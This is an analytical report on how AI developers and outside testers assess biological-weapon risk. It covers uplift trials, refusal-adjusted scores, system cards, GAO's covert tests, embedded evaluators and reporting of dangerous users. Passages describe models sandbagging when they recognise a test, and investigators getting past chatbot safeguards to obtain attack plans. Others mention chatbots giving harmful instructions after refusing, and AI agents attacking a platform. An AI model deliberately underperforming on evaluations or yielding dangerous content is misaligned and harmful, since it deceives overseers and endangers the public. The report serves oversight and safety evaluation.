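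Each argument is sound for the claim it addresses, and the claims are different. The trial is fairly strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. The upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task makes a fivefold effect, like the one seen in the virology questions, unlikely. The trial is much weaker evidence that those models gave no help, and weaker still as evidence about the models of late 2026.

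How far the result applies to newer models depends largely on why the beginners failed. If the main obstacle was clumsy technique, a model that knows more biology will not help much. If it was wrong sequences and materials, a better model could remove it. The difficulties with assembling DNA fit the explanation of wrong sequences and materials, while the popularity of YouTube fits that of clumsy technique. The trial was not designed to separate the two, since participants chose which tasks to attempt and had to finish some before starting others.

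Neither side emphasises that five people with almost no laboratory experience completed the core sequence using only the internet. Beginners can therefore sometimes complete these tasks without AI, and even a modest increase in their chance of success could matter if many people tried. The result does not mean that one beginner in 15 could make a dangerous virus, because the participants had a good laboratory, the right materials available and simplified tasks.

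Another large trial would help, but it would also take too long. The 2025 trial took eight weeks to run and another six months to be published. A developer that wants to release a model next month cannot wait that long, so it has to rely on written tests and the last laboratory trial's findings about older models. Marshall and colleagues do not think such studies can replace tests of the models themselves.

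## Whether a developer's own results can be trusted

A developer that relies on written tests usually chooses the questions, prepares the model, sets the pass mark and decides what to publish. Even an honest developer can make mistakes at each of these steps. The mistakes can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so showing that the tests are unreliable doesn't establish whether the model is safe.

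### Refusals and weak elicitation

Two OpenAI products make one of these mistakes easy to measure because they run on the same underlying model. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's main model. GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October 2026, is a version for biology and drug development that refuses fewer questions and is available only to organisations OpenAI approves. OpenAI did no extra training for it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right.

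Refusals can hide much of a model's ability. The 63.3% score understates the model's knowledge by at least 15 points. On the questions they answered, the two products did about equally well, with roughly 89% correct for Astra and 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6.

OpenAI allows for this by also calculating a score that treats every refusal as a correct answer. This raises GPT-Rosalind-6's score from just under 80%, the level OpenAI uses as a sign of "High" capability, to 85.0%. The adjustment is cautious, since the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

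OpenAI's rule also fails when a model refuses too many questions. When SecureBio compared an unreleased model with older ones, two of the older models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some sets. Under OpenAI's rule, a model that refused 90% of the questions would score at least 90% even if it knew nothing. Ignoring the refused questions is not much better, because the score would then depend on the remaining tenth, which are probably the least dangerous. Testing a version without safeguards is better, but only the developer of a commercial model can supply one.

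Even a model that answers every question may score below its real ability. Meta tested its Code World Model before releasing it for anyone to download. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) records that the model's results on chemical and biological tests varied somewhat with the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and the tools it could use. Meta nevertheless judged that an open release was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. Failing to bring out a model's full ability in testing is a bigger problem when the model can be downloaded, because other people can keep looking for better prompts and tools for years after the developer has stopped.

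Good elicitation can also mislead. Professional testers may get far more out of a model than a beginner would, as the trials with novices suggest. Their results are the right measure of the help an expert team could get, but they overstate the help a typical novice would get.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell someone is testing it, an ability known as evaluation awareness. A neatly worded question about a dangerous virus, with ten statements to mark true or false, does not look much like a message from a real user. If the model did badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, it would appear less capable than it is.

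Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section on evaluation awareness in its chapter on whether a model might sabotage the work of the people who use it, but none in its chapters on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic did not think Claude Opus 4.6 was good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. Even if Anthropic knew exactly how often a model recognised a sabotage test, it could not apply that rate to virology questions, because the two kinds of test look so different.

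Sandbagging could lead a developer to wrongly clear a model. Suppose a model could answer 70% of a question set correctly, but recognises half the questions as part of a test and deliberately gets only 30% of those right. It would score 50%, and a developer with a cut-off of 60% would clear it.

Sandbagging can't produce a high score, so it doesn't undermine the finding that leading models beat virologists on written questions. It matters more for decisions that depend on a model's weaknesses. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold partly because the model rarely produced new ideas and went ahead with plans it had identified as flawed. Such failings are common in language models and probably genuine, but a sandbagging model might show the same ones.

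Evaluation awareness could make a model's safeguards look stronger in tests than they are for real users, if the model refused more often when it recognised a test.

### Easy questions and small samples

A question set stops being useful once most models do very well on it, a problem researchers call saturation. On one set of long virology tasks, Anthropic treats 0.80 out of 1 as the score to watch for. The models it compared when it released Claude Mythos Preview scored between 0.79 and 1.00 (*Section 2*). A much more capable model could improve on the best score by little or nothing, so Anthropic can no longer use the test to tell whether the danger has grown. It also can't use the test to rule out danger, since nearly every model reaches 0.80.

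Developers respond by writing harder tests, which are often smaller and more difficult to mark. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI used for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. In one, Bio-Probe, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI obtained 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers during training. But outsiders can't read them either, and 21 results are too few for a precise estimate. If a model predicted 14 of the 21 correctly, the 95% interval for its true success rate would run from about 45% to 83%, so the test could not distinguish an excellent model from one that was guessing.

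Another of the new tests grades the novelty of computational biology methods that the model invents. A computer can measure whether a method makes accurate predictions, but novelty is harder to score objectively. OpenAI reasonably describes both tests as exploratory.

Small samples widen the margin of error in both directions, but how this affects a decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's small planning trial of Opus 4 left so much uncertainty that the true result could have been above the threshold, so Anthropic added safeguards. It would not have added them on the same evidence if it had required proof that the model was above the threshold. A developer that acts only on statistically significant uplift is more likely to clear its model if it runs a smaller trial.

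Developers also judge new models by comparing them with old ones, so a mistake in assessing one model can carry over to the next. In July 2026, Anthropic began its summary of the risks of Claude Opus 5 by saying that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it depends on the assessment of Fable 5 being correct.

### Comparison groups and pass marks

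Uplift is measured by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, so a weak comparison group inflates it. The people without AI in Anthropic's planning trial had "only basic internet resources", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). If people with a model score 60% and people without it score 20%, the model appears to triple their performance. If the second group had searched better or tried harder and scored 30%, the same model would appear only to double it.

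A trial can also understate what AI has added. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and if people in the internet-only group can see them, the trial compares one AI system with another. The doctor arrested in Gujarat had allegedly used such answers as well as ChatGPT.

The rule for deciding what counts as uplift leaves more room for discretion. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if two comparisons both showed a large enough and statistically significant increase, one for plans written from scratch with the model and one for existing plans revised with it. A model that greatly helped people write new plans but could not improve old ones would not count as providing material uplift. This could easily happen, because in at least one of the four weapons categories the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions.

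Requiring both results reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss. If each comparison had a 70% chance of detecting a real improvement, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 49% of the time. Gupta and colleagues set their criteria before collecting the data, so they could not adjust the criteria to get the answer they wanted. But most of the team worked at Amazon, and they do not name the model, so nobody else can apply a different rule to it.

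#### What the companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scores the policies in which twelve companies set out such rules. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, and they adapted their 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

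Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. Many policies refer to "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much is meaningful. Gupta and colleagues specified how much uplift counts as "material", which is an improvement. But Amazon's own staff helped decide how to apply its safety policy after the company had published it.

Some thresholds have become vaguer. Google DeepMind's earlier policy mentioned specific kinds of help, such as help with "dual-use scientific protocols", whereas the next version referred to "uplift in reference scenarios". Such changes may reflect what a company has learned, but outsiders can't tell unless the company explains them. California's SB 53 may encourage vagueness, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy, and a vague policy is harder to violate.

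SaferAI's scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI had committed to publishing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. The scores also involve a lot of judgement. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. It scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. None of this affects the finding about undefined thresholds, which anyone can confirm by reading the policies.

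### What an outsider can check in one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) is a useful example because the model's release depended on a biological assessment. OpenAI classified the model as High in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. The table shows how far a careful reader can check four of the addendum's claims using the figures that Infobae reports.

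| OpenAI's claim | What an outsider can check | What an outsider cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores 78.3% on hazardous knowledge, or 85.0% if refusals count as correct | Adding the 9.4% of refusals to 78.3% gives 87.7%, so OpenAI apparently counts refusals differently in the two figures | Whether the model knew the answers it refused to give |
| After this adjustment, it passes the High mark on three of four tests | The card lists eight biological tests, so this count leaves out four | Whether passing these marks means that the model could help a real attacker |
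| It is much better at useful science than the previous version, with 49.6% against 28.9% in medicinal chemistry | OpenAI used the largest reasoning budget it tried, and its genomics test used a different set-up from the one customers get | How well the model does in customers' everyday work |
| It still refuses to help make biological weapons | Approved customers might notice if this were false | Whether it is true, for anyone without access |

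The two figures in the first row differ slightly, though both are above 80%. The likely reason is that OpenAI took the model's most common answer from 32 attempts, and a model may refuse a question on some attempts but not on others. A reader would have to ask OpenAI to confirm this.

On the same day, OpenAI corrected a mistake in its card for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio had tested Astra on a set of questions called World Class Bio, and the card gave its score as 61.6%. Astra had been able to search the web during that test, while the models it was compared with had not. The corrected score was 59.2%, so the mistake had made Astra look slightly more capable than it was. Readers can catch a mistake like this only if the developer publishes the conditions of every test.

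Developers often leave those conditions out. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, studied the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. All three were weak on examples of the test questions and on a full list of elicitation conditions. Readers need the examples to judge whether the questions are relevant to a weapon, and the conditions to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little effort to draw out its abilities.

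A company has a good reason not to publish dangerous questions, but that reason doesn't apply to most of the missing details. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), drew on consultation with 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. It includes a three-page template, so following the standard would not be a great burden.

### The transcripts of April 2026

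The New York Times article of April 2026 showed readers material that AI companies usually keep private. Scientists who test chatbots, some of them hired by AI companies, gave the newspaper more than a dozen conversations. David Relman, whose experience opened the article, would not name the chatbot that had alarmed him because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. He said the company had added some safeguards after his tests, but that he considered them insufficient.

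Confidentiality protects dangerous details, but that agreement also covers the product's name, which is not dangerous. Without the name, outsiders can't find out whether the product is still on sale, whether the new safeguards work, or how the company described his findings when it released the model. The company can't easily defend itself either, since readers don't know which company it is.

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one, ChatGPT refused to model how biological material would spread through the air, then did so. Another scientist, who wanted to remain anonymous, asked a Google research tool how to make a virus that once caused a pandemic and received 8,000 words of instructions. He said they were not entirely accurate but could still have helped someone significantly.

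The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Esvelt had claimed that a biologist could easily adapt one of Claude's answers, about a toxin for rodents, to harm people. In response, Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act. Google said that its own biologists had found the information public and harmless, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. The newspaper cited a recent report that Google's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological requests.

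The Times also showed the transcripts to seven outside experts. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University found some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a specialist in biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could assemble a virus but worried about experienced people using AI. These judgements are fairly compatible, because most of the worry was about skilled users and most of the reassurance was about beginners.

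Sanderford's distinction is correct, and the trials with beginners support it. But the companies apply it to transcripts the public can't read, and their own staff judge what counts as enough detail. The scientists' evidence is also limited, because they chose the conversations for being alarming and nobody knows how many harmless ones they left out. Esvelt also wants companies to restrict much more biology to approved users, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. These interests don't make the transcripts false, but everyone who has interpreted them in public had a position to defend.

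### What a company gains from a result

Most of the errors described so far could be unintentional, but commercial incentives make a company more likely to overlook those that benefit it.

A company about to launch a product has an obvious reason to find the product safe. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its work as a whole passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because the work kept the company in a position to do useful things. A company that counts its own survival as a benefit to society will find it hard to conclude that it should stop. Some companies also judge their models against competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues point out that if several companies do this, each can lower its standards because the others have.

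As some sceptics suspect, companies can also gain from finding a model dangerous, since it makes the product sound powerful and the company responsible. But this doesn't simply cancel out the incentive to find a model safe, because the two apply at different thresholds. OpenAI can classify a model as High and still sell it, and Anthropic can do the same with a model it treats as past CB-1, because both have already built the safeguards. At that level, caution does the company fairly little harm and improves its reputation. Finding that a model had passed CB-2 would hurt it far more, since that could require new safeguards or delay a launch. The pressure to find a model safe should therefore be strongest just below the next threshold. Anthropic's caution about Opus 4 is weak evidence that it would be equally strict about CB-2. When Mythos 5 came close to that threshold, Anthropic no longer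 required itself to rule the danger out, and it had recently reworded the definition.

This is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove bias. Anthropic published the facts that make its CB-2 decision look doubtful, including its belief that Mythos 5 could materially help expert teams, which it could have left out. Gupta and colleagues reported that Amazon's unreleased model gave material uplift for radiological weapons. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters and tested it again, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds. Amazon ran the second test too, but a company that cared only about appearances would not have published the first result.

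The unwelcome results that companies publish are only partly reassuring, because readers don't know what the companies chose not to publish. Someone who finds five such results in system cards can't tell whether companies had five or fifty. A company also risks little by publishing a problem it has already fixed.

### What outside testers have found

Outside testers can look for problems that a company missed or kept quiet about. The most detailed recent example is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model, including one without any biological safeguards, so refusals could not hide its abilities. SecureBio found the model highly capable but found no sudden jump in biological ability, since it scored better than its predecessors on some tests and worse on others.

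SecureBio did find a problem with the safeguards on an early version of the model. When OpenAI switched off the automatic filters, leaving only the model's refusal training, the model rarely refused requests for help evading the checks that companies make on synthetic DNA orders. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests more often under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every one. The public was probably never exposed, because versions with all their safeguards on had refused these requests throughout, but the refusal training had been much weaker than it should have been.

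SecureBio had access to the model for only about three weeks before OpenAI released it. It received access on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and finished its report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio's account became public two weeks later, on 2 December. That was enough time before release to find and fix a serious flaw, but not to run anything like an eight-week laboratory trial.

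A test before release also can't show how a model behaves afterwards. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that the same model may respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio followed models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. Most hardly changed, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. Someone who had read only the model's card from launch day would not know about this change, or about one that let more dangerous requests through.

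Government testers have better access to secret information, but the public learns less about their work. Anthropic had CAISI test Claude Opus 4.5's ability to help with biological weapons, and the model's system card describes this testing in less than a page. The UK AI Security Institute's tests are in a different chapter from the biological evaluations. Readers can confirm that government experts were involved, but they can't easily compare the experts' conclusions with Anthropic's.

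The public outside opinions agree with the companies on some points and differ on others. The red-teamers who told Anthropic that Opus 4 was unlike any earlier model supported its decision to add safeguards. SecureBio's ability tests of GPT-6.2 Astra gave no cause for alarm, but its safeguard tests led OpenAI to change the model. Relman and Esvelt thought that companies had let dangerous answers through, and the companies disagreed. These outsiders have criticised safeguards more than ability scores, perhaps because anyone with an account can test safeguards, while testing ability properly requires special access.

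That access depends on the companies. None of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic had committed to an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a company may allow criticism in practice. But testers who expect to need access to the next model have a reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks them to be.

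Funding creates a similar problem. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, meant to help keep AI from assisting weapon-makers, will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The two companies could provide two-thirds of its funding. People also move between the two sides. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who led the study of beginners answering biology questions, has worked at OpenAI since June 2026, a few months after the study came out. His move shows how few people have the skills for this work, and how many of them the companies can afford to hire. It is no reason to doubt his results, which gave less support to the idea that chatbots are harmless than OpenAI might have liked.

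## Which other measurements could check the companies' tests

A company decides which model versions an outside tester such as SecureBio can test, how long it has and sometimes whether it can publish the results. Other checks would depend less on a company's goodwill, and some would also measure things that no test of a model can measure, such as how many people are trying to obtain a pathogen.

### Testing without telling the company

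In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. None of the tests involved biology. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, two chatbots helped plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and two helped plan an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards on all four hindered the investigators at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account. The investigators got past them with common techniques and had a plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours.

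A single success proves that someone can get past a safeguard, so four tests were enough to show this. They cannot show how often an attempt would work or which product is safest. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic on both points. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of a model through misrepresentation.

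GAO also checked whether the plans made sense. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that outside experts confirmed the explosives would detonate. Investigators who visited the proposed targets found that a map showed roads in the wrong place and that high walls would have blocked an attacker's view. For a biological plan, investigators could inspect the target, but they could not safely make a pathogen to test the instructions. They would have to rely on expert opinion, as the companies do.

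GAO's tests did not measure uplift. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but claimed that the chatbots had turned it into plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that when Anthropic asked whether AI had any advantage over an ordinary internet search, GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. GAO's estimate of how long the planning would take without AI is therefore a guess. The investigators also added material from other sources and their own experience, and OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from theirs.

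Covert tests, unlike cooperative tests, can show whether a company notices a dangerous customer. In GAO's tests, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

The results were already old when GAO released them on 18 November. OpenAI said it had taken the requests that produced 325 of the responses and given them to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them. Nobody outside the company has verified OpenAI's claim.

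A biological version of the GAO tests would most directly check what the public can get past a company's filters. It should include a group with only a search engine, and GAO or a similar body should repeat it when companies release major new models. GAO's existing results cannot replace it, because developers have built stricter filters for biology than for bombs.

### Access to unreleased models

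Covert testers can test only released models, whereas CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test some unreleased models with the developer's consent. These institutes could ask every company's models the same secret biology questions. No developer can do this because it has no access to its competitors' unreleased models. Anterola and colleagues argue that because companies rely on their own private tests, others struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. A shared test would help, and a government could design it using classified knowledge of how real attackers work. But if the institutes publish as little as governments have so far, the public will have to trust their results without being able to check them.

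Evaluators embedded in an AI company would see much more. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, because many risks depend on the controls around the model. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this argument.

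Anthropic ran its models without biological filters for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company disclosed the lapse in its August risk report and downgraded its February verdict. Testing the models with a set of questions could not have revealed the gap, because the problem was where the company had switched its filters on. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo designed the method for the risk of people losing control of an AI system, but it would also suit biology. An evaluator with access to internal records could check a claim that every conversation passes through the biological filters.

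By December both companies had started, though biology was a small part of their plans. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

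METR still cannot see customer data, so it probably cannot check the five biology cases in Anthropic's misuse report or look for cases the company missed. SecureBio, the organisation best qualified to judge the biology, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

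OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assignments of the four assessors, METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. All the announced assignments concern whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they did not, and none covers biological weapons. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

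Critics also say OpenAI is giving less access than it promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme gives them less access than employees have.

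An embedded evaluator can also mislead the public by letting a company it barely examined use its name. Apollo negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, which should help readers tell whether it found no problems or was not allowed to look for them. Keeping evaluators financially independent of the company they assess is harder. Anthropic wants this independence, but it pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and already runs a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Accenture is probably too large to need Anthropic's fees, but it still has a reason to keep a business partner happy.

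### Audits and legal powers

A company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient. Required audits, such as those in Illinois's SB 315, remove that option. An auditor could compare a company's published results with its internal records, which readers of system cards cannot see, and count the tests it ran but did not report.

Audits are less useful for deciding whether a model is dangerous. If an auditor checks only that a company followed its own policy, a company with a vague policy will pass easily. Existing commitments to audits may also be weak. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve developers they assessed at 0% for commitments on internal audit. The White House Accord of September 2026, in which leading AI companies agreed to use outside auditors or evaluators, is voluntary.

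The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine the developer. It has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026. A developer cannot simply refuse the Commission as it can a non-profit, but the Commission would need biologists able to design a good test. It might also use its powers only after a model was on sale, too late for the test to inform the decision to release it.

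Courts can also force companies to release records. California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". The suit followed the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A similar case about biology could make internal test results public, but probably long after the decision they informed.

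### Reports of dangerous users

Anthropic expects AI companies to keep gaining information about threats that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack" (quoted by McPhillips). In the United States, they can mostly keep it to themselves, because no law requires them to report customers' questions about weapons, as Herald Business notes. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO tests and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, wants companies to report illegal activity to the police. California's SB 53 does require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but these are mainly serious failures and actual harm, so companies would not normally have to report a customer's alarming questions.

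Shared reporting would show how often people make serious attempts to get help with a weapon. A national body could collect what each person asked, what the model answered, and what the police found when they investigated. The model's answers matter because the Brazilian police received only the suspect's messages. The police findings would show what share of flagged users turn out to be dangerous, which nobody has published. The body could also link the questions one person asked several chatbots, which no single company can do.

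The total number of reports would be as easy to misread as the companies' own counts, because a better filter would produce more reports even if users' behavior had not changed. A legal penalty for failing to report someone would encourage companies to report almost everyone.

Covert testers could help estimate how many dangerous users a company misses. Suppose they open 20 accounts that imitate such users, and the company reports 12 of them. Its detection rate would be about 60%, so if it also reported 30 real users, the true number would be about 50. With only 20 test accounts, the 95% interval for that number would run from roughly 37 to 83. The estimate would be too low if real plotters were more careful than the testers, but it would be better than counting only the users the company reported.

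### DNA orders and police records

Making a virus from its genetic sequence usually requires synthetic DNA. Ordering it is a more serious step than asking an AI model a question, and DNA sellers have records of orders they refused or could not explain. If they pooled these records and published yearly totals, researchers could see whether suspicious orders rose as AI models improved. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, lists DNA screening among the gaps in American protections.

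These records would give an earlier signal than attacks or arrests because they would be more numerous. If there is normally one plot a year, a year with two could easily be chance. A rise from 20 unexplained orders a year to 40 would be very unlikely to be chance, but it might come from better screening or from AI helping honest scientists start more projects. Sellers that do not screen would contribute no records, and a ricin plot would not leave one.

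Police and intelligence records are the best source on intent, which the companies' tests leave out. Agencies could publish yearly counts of biological plots, using the same definition for years before and after ChatGPT's release. When a suspect had used a chatbot, they could also record whether its answers solved a problem that had been holding the plot back. Agencies would have to leave out cases that would expose a source. The counts could rise because more officers were looking, and the public would have little chance to catch an error like the one intelligence agencies made about Iraq's weapons.

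### A laboratory trial for each generation of models

A repeated wet-lab trial would check whether better test scores lead to better laboratory work. The 2025 trial's results cannot show whether this is true for newer models, and that trial required up to 24,000 hours of participants' time. A trial with 250 people in each group could take up to 78,000 hours, so running one for every release would be impractical.

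A trial repeated every year or so would be more realistic. A university or government laboratory could recruit new groups for each round, give some of them the best models available, and keep the harmless tasks the same. Each round would need its own internet-only group, because search engines keep changing. Researchers would need several rounds to see how gains in the laboratory relate to the rise in scores on written tests.

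The study's size determines how large an effect a negative result could rule out. Suppose 17 of 250 people in each group completed the core sequence, which is close to the 2025 rate. The 95% interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates would run from about 0.5 to 1.9, just excluding a doubling. If instead 50 people succeeded with AI and 17 without it, the interval would run from about 1.7 to 5, and chance would be a poor explanation for the difference.

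A trial with beginners reveals little about CB-2, so a separate trial would have to test trained biologists on a difficult but harmless project, with and without AI. There are far fewer trained biologists than beginners to recruit.

### Results that should change minds

The table lists findings that should shift an open-minded reader's view. The figure of nine plots is based on a normal rate of one a year. At that rate, the chance of nine or more in four years is about 2%.

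| Disagreement | What should make a sceptic more worried | What should reassure a supporter of precaution |
|---|---|---|
| What the lack of attacks shows | Nine or more biological plots in four years, with AI solving real problems in several | Steady numbers of plots and unexplained DNA orders over many years, while models improve |
| What suspicious users are doing | Investigators confirm that several of them were working on weapons and that the model moved the work forward | Investigators follow up hundreds of reported users and find almost no weapons work |
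| Whether test scores carry over to the laboratory | Beginners with new models succeed about three times as often as those without them | A trial of 500 people finds no difference, and a trial with experts finds little |
| Whether to trust developers' results | Governments repeatedly find more ability than developers reported | Governments repeatedly find the same ability or less, including in models close to CB-2 |

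If forecasters who know only a model's scores on written tests can predict the next few laboratory trials much better than forecasters predicted the one in 2025, that would show that the tests measure practical ability. People who think that capability tests cannot measure risk would then have reason to take them more seriously. But the tests would be shown to track risk only if suspicious orders and plots also rose and fell with the scores, after allowing for changes in safeguards and detection.

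### What wider monitoring would cost

Reading more conversations would expose people who have done nothing wrong, such as patients, novelists and worried parents who ask chatbots about poisons and infections. Anthropic has good reason to keep customer data from METR, but this means nobody outside the company can check its misuse report. A reasonable compromise would be to give a few vetted reviewers a sample of flagged conversations with the names removed.

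A more serious danger is that companies and governments could keep a common list of suspicious biologists, and a scientist listed by mistake could lose a grant, a visa or a job and might never learn why. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept the researchers in its five cases anonymous in public but shared its findings with governments and other companies. Any duty to report users should therefore come with a high threshold, a time limit on keeping the record and a way to contest it.

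More checking also means more people hold dangerous information. GAO withheld its prompts for this reason, so outsiders cannot repeat its tests, just as they cannot repeat the companies'. Each evaluator with an unprotected model is another target for thieves. Such models should stay on the developer's premises or in a government facility, but evaluators should remain free to publish their conclusions.

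Delay also has a downside, because the same models help people develop vaccines and drugs. Holding every release until a laboratory trial had finished could keep a useful model from scientists for more than half a year. An ongoing trial that ran alongside releases would avoid most of that delay, but any bad result would come after the model was already in use. The company could still tighten its filters or withdraw the model, unless it had released the model for anyone to download, so the case for waiting is strongest for downloadable models.

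Covert tests and yearly totals of DNA orders would be good places to start, because neither requires anyone to read more private conversations or delay a release. Requiring companies to report users is harder to justify until someone knows how many of the users they already flag are dangerous. Researchers could find out through a small study that follows up a few hundred closed accounts under a court's supervision.
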